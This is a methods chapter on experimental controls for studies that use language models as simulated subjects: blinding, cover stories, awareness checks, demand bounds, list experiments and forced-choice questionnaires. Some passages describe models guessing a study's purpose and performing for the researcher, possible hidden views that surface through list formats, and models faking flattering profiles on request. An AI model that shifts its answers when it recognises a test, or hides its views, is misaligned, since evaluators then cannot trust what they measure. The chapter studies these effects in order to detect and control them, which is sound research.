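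## Experimental controls: blinding, cover stories, awareness checks and demand bounds

When the audit team hid Heider's theory from the agents in the social balance simulation, they also hid who liked whom, so it's unclear which of the two changed the result. Psychologists have faced this kind of problem for decades and have developed controls for it. Each control relies on an assumption about the subject, and some of these assumptions don't hold for a language model.

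### Blinding and the invented customer

Blinding keeps the subject, the experimenter or both from knowing the hypothesis or the assigned condition. A shopper who sees only one price has little reason to suspect that the researcher is varying prices, and so can't help or hinder the study. The method also relies on people existing before the experiment starts. Random assignment produces groups with similar incomes and habits because these were settled before the shoppers saw a price, so the price can't affect them.

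Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that a simulated shopper fails this condition. The model generates the shopper as it processes the prompt, and the price can affect any detail the prompt leaves out. If a pack of cola costs twice the usual amount, the model may simulate a more expensive shop or a rise in all cola prices, so the researcher has changed more than the one thing intended.

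Gui and Toubia tested this on 40 supermarket products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the regular price, with 50 answers from GPT-4o-mini for every combination. In one set of prompts, the model filled in a blank, such as what the customer paid last time, what a competing product cost or how many days remained before the product expired. All three numbers rose with the product's price. In another set, the model decided whether to buy. The researchers also put the purchase questions to a representative sample of Americans and kept 991 of them in the analysis. People bought less as prices rose, whereas the model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even excluding the price of zero.

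The model seems to have answered a different question from the one the researchers had in mind. There are two:

*P(purchase | the price happens to be p)*

*P(purchase | the researcher sets the price to p)*

The first question is about shops as they are, where a high price tends to go with expensive competitors. The second is the one an experiment answers. The blind prompt fits both questions, and because their answers differ, even a perfect model must get one of them wrong.

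Adding the missing background to the prompt, such as the customer's age and income, improved the demand curve but didn't fix it. When the prompt gave the price of a competing cola, $8.26, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than its rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the rival's price, but mentioning it in the prompt makes it hard to ignore. In a further test with descriptions of real people, the average error in the predicted purchase rate fell from 0.225 to 0.097 when the researchers added a measure of how easily a person spends money to 14 demographic facts. The error rose again to 0.193 as they added numeracy, environmental attitudes, personality and other traits.

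Gui and Toubia prefer not to blind the model. They tell it that the price is a random draw from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the draw. The model then predicts what the customer will do. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397. Training the model on the survey answers helped far more, but unblinding still reduced the error, to 0.113 from 0.134 for a model blinded in both training and use.

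An error of 0.397 is large. Answering "50%" for every product and price could never be off by more than 0.5, so the blind model did worse than that strategy would have, and the unblinded model may not have done much better. The test with real people's descriptions used blind prompts and had much lower errors. It used a different group of people and possibly a different model, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a good description of the customer may help more than a description of the experiment. The unblinded prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Testing two more prompts, one for a customer who knows the design and one for an expert who doesn't, would show which change helped.

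This remedy has a drawback, because it makes the model a forecaster rather than a subject. That hardly matters to a company that wants a sales forecast, but it is a serious problem in a study of whether a group of agents will polarise, because agents who know that the study is about polarisation may act out the theory. *The PIMMUR Principles* therefore calls for unaware agents.

The two pieces of advice conflict less than they appear to, because Gui and Toubia's problem comes from missing facts about the simulated world, whereas the case for unaware agents concerns facts about the study. For a one-shot forecast of how people will respond to a treatment, it makes sense to reveal the design and call the result a forecast. In an AI-society simulation, the researcher can withhold the study's purpose but still supply facts about the world, writing every agent's history, budget and circumstances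 before assigning conditions and using the same text in the treated and control societies. The fill-in-the-blank prompts then make a useful balance check. If copies of an agent give different answers about last month's prices depending on the condition, the treatment has changed what they assume about their background, and the researcher should add the missing fact. Each added fact risks drawing too much attention to itself, so it is better to add only those that the check shows to be necessary.

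### Cover stories and the missing naive subject

A cover story gives subjects a false but believable account of the study's purpose. Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, warned that even an ingenious story may deceive the experimenter rather than the subject.

Orne illustrated how much the story can matter with a lie detection study he ran with Lawrence Gustafson. In an earlier experiment, people who heard that the machine had caught their first lie became harder to catch the second time. This was a problem for interrogators, who routinely begin by showing a suspect that the machine works. Orne and Gustafson found that many students believed only habitual liars could beat a lie detector, and an honest student who believed this would want to be caught. So they told one group that only habitual liars could beat the machine, and told another that highly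 intelligent and mature people could. Each student drew a numbered card and tried to conceal the number while the machine recorded skin responses. The experimenter then told half of each group, chosen at random, that the machine had caught them.

On the next card, students who had got the result they wanted, whether that was fooling the machine or being detected, were harder to detect. Those who had hoped to fool it and failed became easier to detect, like the interrogators' suspects. The same feedback had opposite effects depending on a few sentences of background. Orne thought both stories worked because they were plausible to these particular students. Plausibility is harder to judge for a model, because its training text includes many textbook accounts of psychologists using cover stories.

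Researchers who study people can also recruit subjects who have never heard of the experiment. Orne remarked that psychology students who have read the original paper are not the same subjects as students who haven't. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1991 study in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the textbook equilibrium in coordination games. A researcher worried about this can recruit from another field, such as chemistry. But a capable model that wasn't trained on the literature is usually not available. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that asking a current model to answer as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date does not reliably remove what it learned from later text.

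Models trained only on old text come closest to naive subjects. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, which predates Asch's line experiments, Orne's push-up requests and the official account of the Hawthorne experiments. Yakura and colleagues mention a proposal to use such models as simulated participants from populations that no longer exist, whereas the PIMMUR audit team suggested them as controls. If an effect appears in Talkie, the model probably didn't learn it from reports of the experiment, but it could still be imitating how people in novels and newspapers behave in front of a supervisor.

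Talkie has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations, because modern material slipped through the filter. Its post-training is a bigger concern here. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, and they concede that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically. An earlier version wrote in listicles after post-training, which could also teach the model to give socially approved answers. They also trained a "modern twin" of the untuned model, with the same architecture but on web text. Comparing Talkie with its twin is fairer than comparing it with a commercial model many times larger, though the two sets of training text differ in far more than their coverage of psychology.

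Most researchers will have to disguise the experiment instead, as Bose did with symbol strings and made-up commodities. Bose admits that nobody can verify whether invented material is absent from a model's training data, and the model can still recognise a familiar structure when the details are new. For an AI-society simulation, it helps to write at least two cover stories that suggest different purposes. A commons problem could be about a shared cold store in one and a shared printing budget in the other. If the result changes with the story, as it did with the lie detector, it depends on cues the researcher doesn't yet understand.

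A small pilot can show how agents understand the cover story. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, built a tool that gives a draft study to 50 simulated participants and looks for disagreements in their reasoning about what a question means. One draft question asked how often people had come across AI-made content, but some simulated participants based their answers on how well they could spot it instead. The personas don't have to be realistic for this to work, since a question with two readings is faulty no matter who notices the second one. The tool is meant to improve studies of people, but reading agents' reasoning in the same way would show whether some of them take the cold store for a test of honesty.

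### Asking what the subject guessed

Orne proposed three ways to check what cues a study gives its subjects. He called them quasi-controls because they test the procedure rather than the hypothesis.

The simplest awareness check is to ask people afterwards what they thought the experiment was about, what the researcher hoped to find and how others would have reacted. Subjects and researchers are both reluctant to admit that a subject has caught on, which Orne called a "pact of ignorance". People may also work out the purpose only at the very end, or even during the interview, when it can no longer have affected what they did. Orne's solution was to stop separate groups at different points and interview each one. He didn't want a group to continue after its interview, because the questions would have made people suspicious.

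This expensive procedure is cheap with agents. The researcher copies an agent's transcript after round five, questions the copy and discards it, and the original continues without having seen the question. The copy also has no fee to lose by admitting that it guessed the study's purpose. The question can still give it hints, as in the PIMMUR audit, where models were told that somebody was studying a phenomenon on them. It is therefore better to ask "What is going on here?" first and mention research only later. Even then, a correct answer shows that the original could have guessed the purpose, but not whether it did.

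Orne's second check was the "non-experiment". People from the same population as the subjects see the room and equipment, hear the procedure and then answer as if they had taken part. In a drug study, they would look at the pill without swallowing it. If their answers match the real subjects' answers, the real subjects could have guessed what to do, though this doesn't prove that they acted on a guess. In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem described experiments on cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs) to people who hadn't taken part. Their answers closely resembled the published results, which dissonance researchers had presented as contrary to common sense.

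The third check uses simulators. In Orne's hypnosis research, these were people who pretended to be hypnotised, and the experimenter didn't know who was pretending. When the simulators did everything the hypnotised subjects did, the experiment had failed to show that hypnosis has any special property, although it might still have one.

With a language model, the non-experiment can be the same as the experiment. Someone who has only looked at a pill has not received the treatment, but a model that reads a one-paragraph scenario has received all of it. Gui and Toubia's unblinded prompt is close to a non-experiment, since the model learns the whole design and predicts what a customer unaware of it would do. They use the predictions as data, whereas Orne insisted that quasi-controls "can never yield substantive data".

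When a simulation runs for many rounds, researchers can give fresh copies of the model the rules and ask them to predict where the group will end up, without putting them through any of the interaction. If the prediction is right, the agents may have needed only the instructions to get there. If the agents end up somewhere the copies didn't expect, it is harder to explain the result as a performance of what the researcher wanted. Other copies could serve as simulators, receiving the control version and an instruction to act as though they had been through the treatment. If their behaviour is indistinguishable from the treated agents', the experiment has not shown any effect beyond what acting could produce.

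#### Why not drop the runs that guessed?

Excluding runs in which the model worked out the study's purpose can create a bias where there was none, even though many researchers who study people exclude participants who worked it out.

Suppose there are 100 control runs and 100 treated runs, and half the runs in each condition contain long, careful reasoning. Careful runs score 60 in the control condition and 80 in the treated condition, while the other runs score 40 and 60. The averages are 50 and 70, so the treatment effect is 20 points. Suppose also that only the treatment reveals the study's purpose, that the model guesses it in 40 of the 50 careful treated runs, and that guessing doesn't affect any score.

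If the researcher drops those 40 runs, 10 careful and 50 less careful runs remain in the treated condition. Their average is (10 × 80 + 50 × 60) ÷ 60, or 63.3. The control average is still 50, so the estimated effect falls to 13.3 points. A reader would probably conclude that awareness had inflated the original result by half, even though awareness had no effect.

The main analysis should therefore keep every run. Researchers can also report results separately for runs in which the model did and didn't guess the study's purpose, but they shouldn't treat the difference as the effect of guessing. To measure that effect, they have to tell the model the purpose in a randomly chosen subset of runs.

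### Putting bounds on demand

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth turned that idea into a way to bound how much demand could have distorted results. Since researchers can't remove every hint, they add stronger ones in both directions and measure how far behaviour moves. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people. Their weak cue read "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" do more (or less) of something than they normally would. Their strong cue read "You will do us a favor" by doing so. The wording of the weak cue keeps it truthful, because the researchers did expect the instructions to shift behaviour in the stated direction.

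Behaviour under the positive and negative weak cues differed by a modest 0.13 standard deviations on average. The gap was close to zero for unpaid effort and reached 0.29 for the player who returns money in the trust game. With the strong cues, it averaged about 0.6 and reached 1.06. People can therefore respond considerably to what a researcher wants when the researcher says it plainly.

The bounds on a treatment effect come from the two most extreme comparisons:

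*lower bound = treated with negative cue − control with positive cue*

*upper bound = treated with positive cue − control with negative cue*

De Quidt and colleagues used this method to bound the effect of performance pay on effort. The effect was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations with weak cues and between 0.23 and 1.21 with strong ones. Both ranges were above zero, so demand alone could not explain why paid people worked harder.

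Here is an invented example for a simulation in which the outcome runs from 0 to 100.

| Cue | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 40 | 60 |
| None | 45 | 65 |
| Positive | 55 | 72 |

Without cues the effect is 65 − 45 = 20 points. The lower bound is 60 − 55 = 5 and the upper bound is 72 − 40 = 32. The effect is positive even at the lower bound, though it might be only a quarter of its apparent size. When both groups receive the same cue, the effect is 20 points under the negative cue and 17 under the positive one. De Quidt and colleagues show that the average of these two, here 18.5, approximates the effect without demand if the cues are strong enough to settle every subject's belief about what the researcher wants. These bounds ignore sampling error, which widens them.

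The method mainly assumes that a positive cue doesn't lower the outcome, that a negative cue doesn't raise it, and that both cues are at least as informative as the hints already in the study. Behaviour without any demand should then lie between the two cued results. The cues also mustn't change the task in some other way. When de Quidt and colleagues gave people the same task with and without a strong cue, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and 5% moved in the opposite direction.

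A model could break any of these assumptions. A model trained against flattery might move in the opposite direction to a blunt cue, and the cue might also make it suspect a test when it hadn't before. Researchers can check the first assumption on average by seeing whether the outcome without a cue falls between the outcomes with the two cues, as it does in the table, but they can't check the second directly. Suppose the agents recognise a famous experiment in the treated condition, and this alone raises their score from 45 to 65, so the true effect is zero. If the negative cue only lowers the score to 60, the bounds run from 5 to 32 and exclude zero.

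The opposite problem is probably more common. A model may treat "we expect more" as an instruction, so that the outcome goes to 100 under one cue and 0 under the other. The bounds are then valid but too wide to be useful. Weak wording makes this less likely, and piloting several wordings shows how much the result depends on them.

Agents in a society affect one another, so the researcher should assign cues to whole societies, with every agent in a society getting the same cue. Even then, a group may move in the wrong direction when all its members comply. In the naming game, for example, two players trying harder to agree may each switch to the other's word and fail to match again. The check on the order of the outcomes therefore has to use the group result.

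### What gets easier, and what gets harder

Using language models as subjects nearly eliminates some problems of human experiments. A person who goes through both conditions remembers the first, but a researcher can run each condition on a fresh copy of an agent, with the same starting text and no shared memory. The researcher can also give the treated and control societies the same personas and the same sequence of bad harvests, so that they differ only in the treatment and in the randomness of text generation.

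Researchers can also easily run a language-model study without interacting with the subject themselves. Orne reports a 1959 thought experiment by Charles Slack, in which researchers would contact subjects by mail, give all instructions in writing and record the answers by machine. Orne agreed that this would control much of the experimenter's influence, but pointed out that the subjects would still form theories about the study. Researchers now run language-model studies in much the same way. Software can assign the conditions, send the prompts and remove the labels before anyone scores the transcripts. But researchers' hopes can still affect how they word the prompts and which analysis they report.

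Sample size is harder than it looks. Thousands of answers from one model are not thousands of people. If several answers come from each persona, a standard formula from survey research gives the number of independent answers they are worth:

*effective number = total answers ÷ (1 + (answers per persona − 1) × r)*

where *r* is the correlation between answers from the same persona. Take 20 personas with 50 answers each and a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 answers are worth about 39, and no amount of further sampling from those personas would bring the figure above 40. With 200 personas and five answers each, the same 1,000 answers are worth 333. All of this applies to conclusions about one model. A claim about language models in general needs several of them.

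Bose states that the trials in PsyAgentBench are not independent samples and analyses each combination of conditions (120 to 160 scored answers) separately, which is much better than pooling everything. The reported confidence intervals may still be too narrow, because they treat the answers within a combination as independent, although these answers come from 20 repeats of a short list of items. In a simulation of interacting agents, the independent unit is normally the society, so ten societies of 30 agents give ten independent observations.

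Exact repetition also requires that the model remain available. Gui and Toubia requested a dated version of GPT-4o-mini so that every answer came from the same system, but a company can withdraw a dated version. Open weights are safer for experiments that others should be able to repeat, and saved transcripts at least let them repeat the scoring.

Results also depend on how the researcher sets up the model. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested nine models, varying the randomness or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information and whether the model saw the questions singly, by scale or all together. Each of the 252 resulting combinations was defensible, and each had to reproduce the answers of the same 85 people to two short questionnaires. The combinations varied substantially in how well they ranked the people, matched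 the spread of answers and recovered the correlation between the questionnaires. Those that did well on one of these measures often did badly on another. A researcher who tries a dozen set-ups and reports the best one can therefore find support for many conclusions.

Prompt wording adds to the variation. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), three versions of a prompt with the same information produced scores up to 13.3 percentage points apart, though changing the design of the agents made a bigger difference in every comparison. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found that models often matched the direction of a human effect but differed on its size.

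Answers that resemble people's are a poor reason to choose a set-up or to trust the effects it estimates. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this on data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment with 11 messages about climate change. They chose among prompts by how closely three models matched the control group, which is all that a researcher without experimental results could do. The winning prompt, which showed the model answers from similar respondents, gave the most realistic answers in all three models but made the estimated effects of the messages worse in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of climate action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. If no experiment on people is available to check against, the safest course is to fix the set-up in advance and report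 how much the result changes under the alternatives.

### A protocol for one simulation

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether publicity reduces overuse of a shared resource. In each society, twelve agents keep market stalls and share a cold store for 20 weeks. If they store more than 60 crates in total in a week, everything spoils. In the treated societies, a board on the door lists what each stallholder stored the week before. The outcome is the percentage of weeks without spoilage.

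1. Decide whether the claim is about these models or about people. A claim about people also needs data from a human group in a comparable situation. Write down the outcome, the model versions, the settings, the number of societies and the analysis before the main run.
2. Write the stallholders' biographies, their stock and the weather before assigning conditions, and use them in both. Describe the rules fully, but say nothing about cooperation, commons problems or research.
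3. Run five societies on the cold store and five on a second story, such as the printing budget. Read the reasoning for misunderstandings. Ask fresh copies in each condition to fill in facts that the board shouldn't affect, such as last year's profits, and repair the background if the answers differ.
4. Give the complete rules to 40 fresh copies and ask them to predict the outcome with and without the board. Keep the predictions for comparison with the results.
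5. Run 40 societies in each of six groups, with and without the board and with a negative cue, no cue or a positive cue. The positive cue could be "We expect groups with these instructions to overfill the store less often than they normally would." This makes 240 observations, not 2,880. If societies typically differ by 20 points, the comparison without cues has a margin of error of about 9 points.
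6. Copy two agents from every society after weeks 1, 10 and 20, ask the copies what is going on and then what they think the exercise is for, and delete them. Keep all the societies in the analysis, whatever the copies answered.
7. Remove any mention of the board and the cues from the transcripts before a person or another model scores anything that needs judgement. Software can count the spoiled weeks.
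8. Report the difference without cues first, then the bounds with their sampling error, then how often the copies guessed the purpose. Repeat the comparison without cues using the second story and a model from another developer, and publish every set-up tried, including those from the pilot. If the bounds include zero, demand could account for the whole effect, and if the second story reverses the result, the finding is about the cold store and not about publicity.

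## Questionnaire controls: indirect questions, forced choice and rewording

Blinding and cover stories do little to prevent lying on a question such as "Have you ever evaded tax?", because the question itself makes people want to lie. Survey researchers have therefore developed methods that hide each person's answer from the interviewer, make people choose between equally flattering answers, or reword the question so that an unflattering answer is easier to give.

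### Randomised response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965. The respondent spins a spinner that the interviewer can't see. With probability *p* it points to "I have evaded tax", and otherwise to "I have never evaded tax". The respondent says only whether the chosen statement is true, so the interviewer hears a yes or a no without knowing which statement it refers to. If everyone answers truthfully,

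*share of yes answers = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − s)*

where *s* is the true share of tax evaders. The researcher knows *p* and can solve for *s*:

*s = (share of yes answers + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)*

Suppose the spinner picks the first statement 70% of the time and 380 of 1,000 people say yes. Then *s* is 0.08 ÷ 0.4, or 20%. A yes reveals little about the person who gave it, because it raises the chance that they evaded tax only from 20% to about 37%. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) describes this protection in general terms, as a limit on how much more likely someone with the sensitive attribute is to give any answer than someone without it. Here an evader is about 2.3 times (0.7 ÷ 0.3) as likely to say yes as a non-evader. In this example, the method needs about nine times as many people to be as precise as a direct question that everyone answered truthfully.

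It is unclear whom the method would protect when the respondent is a language model. A person's secret is safe because the researcher gets only one noisy answer from each of many people. In a study of a single model, all 1,000 noisy answers come from the same respondent, and averaging them reveals the tendency the method was supposed to hide. A model that understood the procedure and had something to conceal would have no reason to be more candid. In a silicon sample, each persona could answer once, but a persona has no job or reputation to lose.

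The spinner is also a problem. If the researcher's software spins it and puts the result in the prompt, the model can't check that nobody else sees it. If the model has to make the random choice itself, it may not use the required probability. Suppose the true share is 20% and the model picks the first statement 80% of the time instead of 70%. It will answer yes 32% of the time, and the formula, which assumes 70%, will estimate the share at 5%. There appears to be no published test of randomised response on a language model.

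### List experiments

A list experiment hides the answer in a total. Researchers divide people into two groups at random. One group reads, say, four harmless statements and reports how many of them are true, without saying which. The other group reads the same statements plus a sensitive one. The estimate is

*share who agree with the sensitive statement = average count with it − average count without it*

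If the averages are 2.35 and 2.10, about 25% of people agree with the sensitive statement. This assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the others. The harmless statements also have to divide opinion, because someone who agrees with all five statements must report "five", which reveals their answer to the sensitive one. With 500 people in each group and counts that typically vary by about one, the margin of error is large, at about 12 percentage points.

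A list question, which asks only how many statements a respondent agrees with, might change a model's answers even though the model has no privacy to protect. Post-training may teach a model not to write that torture is acceptable without affecting whether it includes that statement in a count of 3. If so, the list would bypass a habit limited to one answer format rather than reveal a view the model had been hiding.

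In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) ran list experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. He told the models that this was an academic survey and asked how many statements they agreed with. The basic list contained two facts (the Earth revolves around the Sun, dolphins are mammals) and two falsehoods (two plus two equals five, the Earth is flat). The sensitive statements were that torture, mass surveillance, a first nuclear strike and discrimination "can sometimes be justified". Chupilkin added these one at a time, collecting 100 answers from each model with the added statement and 100 without it, and shuffled the order of the statements. As a placebo, he added the statement that the Sun rises in the West.

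The placebo did not change the counts in any model, so a longer list did not by itself produce a higher count. Chupilkin also asked about each statement directly, 100 times as a yes-or-no question and 100 times on a 0-to-100 agreement scale.

| Model | Count rose for | Said yes to | Above 50 on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All four statements | None | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | All four statements | Surveillance | Surveillance |
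| GPT-5 | Surveillance | Surveillance | Surveillance |

Chupilkin concludes that the lists uncovered "hidden approval" of mass surveillance in all three models, and of torture, discrimination and a first nuclear strike in some. But Gemini and GPT-5 also approved of surveillance when asked directly, so only Claude's approval of it could have been hidden.

The basic list does not conceal a model's answer to the sensitive statement. Any current model should agree with exactly two of the list's four statements, so a count of three after the sensitive one is added reveals agreement with it as clearly as a yes would. Chupilkin sensibly mixed facts with falsehoods to keep counts from clustering at zero or the maximum, but the list also needs statements on which the respondent's answer is hard to predict. If Claude had been concealing its approval of torture from the researcher, it would have had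 the same reason to report two as to answer no to a direct question.

The surrounding statements may also have changed how the model interpreted the task. Next to claims about dolphins and the shape of the Earth, "Torture can sometimes be justified" looks like an item in a true-or-false quiz. A model could count it as true because some ethical theories allow torture in extreme cases, and still answer no when a direct question seems to ask for its own position. Chupilkin's paper is ambiguous on this point, since the prompt asks how many statements the model agrees with but the formula refers to statements "judged correct".

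Agreement would not mean much in any case, because a single justified example makes "can sometimes be justified" true. Someone who opposes nearly all surveillance might accept it at an airport during a terrorist alert. The models expressed some agreement with more statements on the 0-to-100 scale than in the yes-or-no version, which suggests that they held a qualified view and rounded it differently in each format. A model that rates its agreement at 40 out of 100 might say no to a direct question but still include the statement when counting how many it agrees with.

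A better design would use harmless opinions on which the model's answers vary from run to run, so that a count of three could arise in several ways. It would also compare the list with a direct question on a mildly contested statement, such as "Lying to a friend can sometimes be justified". If the list produced more agreement there too, the format rather than hidden approval would explain the difference. The placebo about the Sun can't provide this check because it is false under any reading.

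Chupilkin cautions against treating the results as a model's true beliefs, and suggests that list experiments could also show how stable a model's judgements are across formats. The results are better evidence about stability than about true beliefs. Whatever the reason, GPT-5 gave consistent answers and the other two models did not.

### Vignettes that disguise the topic

Researchers can also hide the topic of a question. For example, they can describe invented rental applicants who differ in gender, occupation, hobby and several other ways, and ask landlords how likely they would be to invite each one to a viewing, rather than ask whether they would turn away a transgender tenant. The landlords may not notice which difference the researchers are studying. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave four surveys of this kind to roughly 500 people each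 and to eleven open models.

On the five-point scale for landlords, people rated trans women 0.21 points lower than otherwise identical men. The post-trained version of Mistral 7B rated them 0.15 points higher. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated them 0.18 points lower, and the post-trained version rated them 0.05 points higher. Most of the models still favoured stereotypical answers on a multiple-choice test in which the text didn't contain the answer. Weeber and colleagues conclude that vignettes reduce social desirability bias in people but not in models, because a word such as "trans" triggers the favourable response that the model learned in post-training.

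The study's design does not fully support the first part of this conclusion. Weeber and colleagues rely on earlier research for the claim that vignettes make people more candid. They did not ask people or models direct questions on the same topics, so their results can't show how much the disguise changed anyone's answers. Post-training is also only part of the explanation, since the base version of Mistral 7B already rated trans women 0.17 points higher than men. The study does show that disguising the topic is not enough to make models answer like people.

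Hiding a person's group label, such as their race, may work better than hiding the purpose of the question. Weeber and colleagues cite research by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models showed little open prejudice when a prompt named a person's race, but substantial bias when the only clue to race was the person's use of African American English. Researchers surveying people can include the label among a dozen other details and hope that respondents don't dwell on it.

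### Choosing between equally flattering statements

On an ordinary rating scale, a respondent can agree with every flattering statement. In a forced-choice questionnaire, the respondent picks which of two statements describes them better, and if both are equally flattering, neither choice makes a better impression.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a Big Five questionnaire from pairs of statements matched for desirability. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 98 personality statements from 1 to 9. The two models' ratings of single adjectives correlated at 0.95 with human ratings, so their ratings of the statements were probably accurate enough to use. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs in which the two statements concern different traits and differ in desirability by at most 0.18 points.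 "Respect others", for example, is paired with "Remain calm under pressure". Respondents answer on a seven-point scale, from the left statement being much more accurate to the right one being much more accurate.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic completed the questionnaire as 50 personas whose trait levels the researchers had set. Each persona answered once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to give "a really good impression". The models also rated the same 60 statements one by one on an ordinary scale. For each model and trait, the researchers calculated

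*shift = average of (score when faking − score when honest) ÷ standard deviation of these differences*

and reversed the sign for neuroticism, so that a positive number always means a more flattering profile. Nine models and five traits give 45 comparisons for each format. With ordinary ratings, all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With matched pairs, only four were.

The researchers scored the pairs with a statistical model because counting choices would give every respondent the same total. A point for agreeableness would be a point lost for calmness, so nobody could score high on everything. In the model, a statement's appeal depends on the respondent's level of the trait and on how strongly the statement reflects that trait. The answer to a pair depends on the difference in appeal between the two statements. Software then estimates the trait levels and statement properties that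 best account for all the answers together. The researchers scored the ordinary ratings with a related model.

Okada and colleagues checked whether the forced-choice pairs still gave meaningful scores by correlating the estimated scores with the levels they had assigned to the personas. Ordinary ratings often recovered these levels better, though most of the correlations for pairs were 0.50 or higher. The comparison somewhat favored the ratings, because there were 60 of them and only 30 answers from the pairs.

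#### What matched pairs cannot register

The published list of pairs suggests another reason why so few of the shifts were significant. In all 30 pairs, either both statements describe socially desirable traits or both describe undesirable ones. If a model pretends to be kinder, calmer, more organised, more outgoing and more curious, all by about the same amount, the appeal of both statements in a pair rises or falls by a similar amount, and its choices barely change. The instruction to make a good impression produced this kind of overall improvement on the rating scale. The pairs may therefore have failed to detect much of the faking, without making the models any more honest.

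The check on the personas can't show whether the questionnaire distinguishes a persona that is admirable in every respect from an ordinary one. A correlation of 0.50 or more with the true trait levels could come from a score that records only how far each trait lies above or below the persona's own average. Given the correlations between traits that Okada and colleagues used to create the personas, the correlation for such a score would still be about 0.74.

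Matched pairs are therefore better for comparing a model's traits, such as whether it is more agreeable than conscientious, than for measuring how agreeable it is. Adding pairs whose statements differ in desirability would give more information about the overall level of a trait, but a model could easily fake its answers to those pairs.

#### Faking on request

The experiment tells the model to make a good impression, so it measures how far the model can distort its profile when asked. Mummolo and Peterson similarly used a cash bonus to test whether survey respondents could help a researcher when they had a reason to. Neither result shows how much distortion occurs spontaneously. Comparing a model's "honest" answers with those it gives to make a good impression could even be misleading about that, because a model whose "honest" answers were already flattering would have less room to shift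 and would look more resistant to faking.

The use of personas further limits what the result shows. A model playing an irritable, disorganised person who wants to impress is imitating a job applicant, and may do so without any tendency to flatter itself. The formula also counts a small change as a large shift if it is nearly the same for all 50 personas. Okada and colleagues point out that researchers could use their measure without an instruction to fake. For example, they could give both formats in short and long batches, as Salecha and colleagues did with ratings, and test whether the matched pairs remove the shift that appears when a model recognises the questionnaire.

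### Rewording the question

Silicon samples pose a different problem, because the aim is to reproduce how a population answers. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, created 5,441 synthetic respondents, matching the number of people in the 2020 American National Election Studies data they used. They drew each respondent's age, race, gender, party and four other characteristics from the proportions in that survey. Two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4.1 mini then answered ten of the survey's questions, on subjects such as refugees, gun laws and health insurance.

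Five annotators had identified the socially approved answer to nine of the ten questions, and judged that the question on the economy had none. For questions whose answers have no natural order, the measure of bias is

*desirability gap = share of model answers that are the approved one − share of human answers that are*

For ordered scales, the researchers compared the average positions instead. With the original wording, the average gap was positive in every model, at 0.22 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 0.12 for the 70-billion-parameter one and 0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini.

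Chapala and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt. In one, they asked what "this respondent" would think and, for some questions, also used more neutral language. In another, they reversed the question. In the other two, they kept the original question and added text before it, either describing the respondent as logical and objective or requesting sincere answers. They later tested the third-person phrasing on its own.

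The table shows how each version changed the average size of the gap, regardless of direction. A negative number means the model came closer to the human answers. With the original wording, the average sizes were 0.314, 0.178 and 0.198. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval, calculated across questions, excludes zero.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
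| Third person with neutral wording | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Third person only | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
| Reversed question (six questions) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Appeal to logic | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Appeal to sincerity | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

Third-person phrasing helped two of the three models but removed only about a fifth of the gap, and the extra edits to the wording added little. Most of the other improvements are too uncertain to generalise beyond these nine questions. Rewording can also backfire. On same-sex marriage, the larger Llama model already chose the approved answer less often than people did, and the neutral third-person version widened the difference.

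Reversal had looked more promising in Salecha and colleagues' personality questionnaire, where it roughly halved GPT-4's favourable shift. An opinion question is harder to reverse without changing what it asks. The original question on gender roles was about a man who works outside the home while a woman looks after it. The reversed version was about a couple who share both kinds of work, and all three models' answers moved much further from the human data. People, too, might have answered the two versions differently, since approving of one arrangement doesn't mean disapproving of the other.

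The appeal to sincerity, which told the models that "your responses will not be evaluated or judged", made GPT-4.1 mini's answers less like people's. Chapala and colleagues suggest that such a promise may draw attention to evaluation, although they did not test this. The closed-session notice in Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's debates had the same weakness. The appeal to sincerity also asked for "your genuine thoughts and feelings" when the model was meant to answer as someone else, which may have turned it back towards its own default opinions.

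#### Why the third person might help

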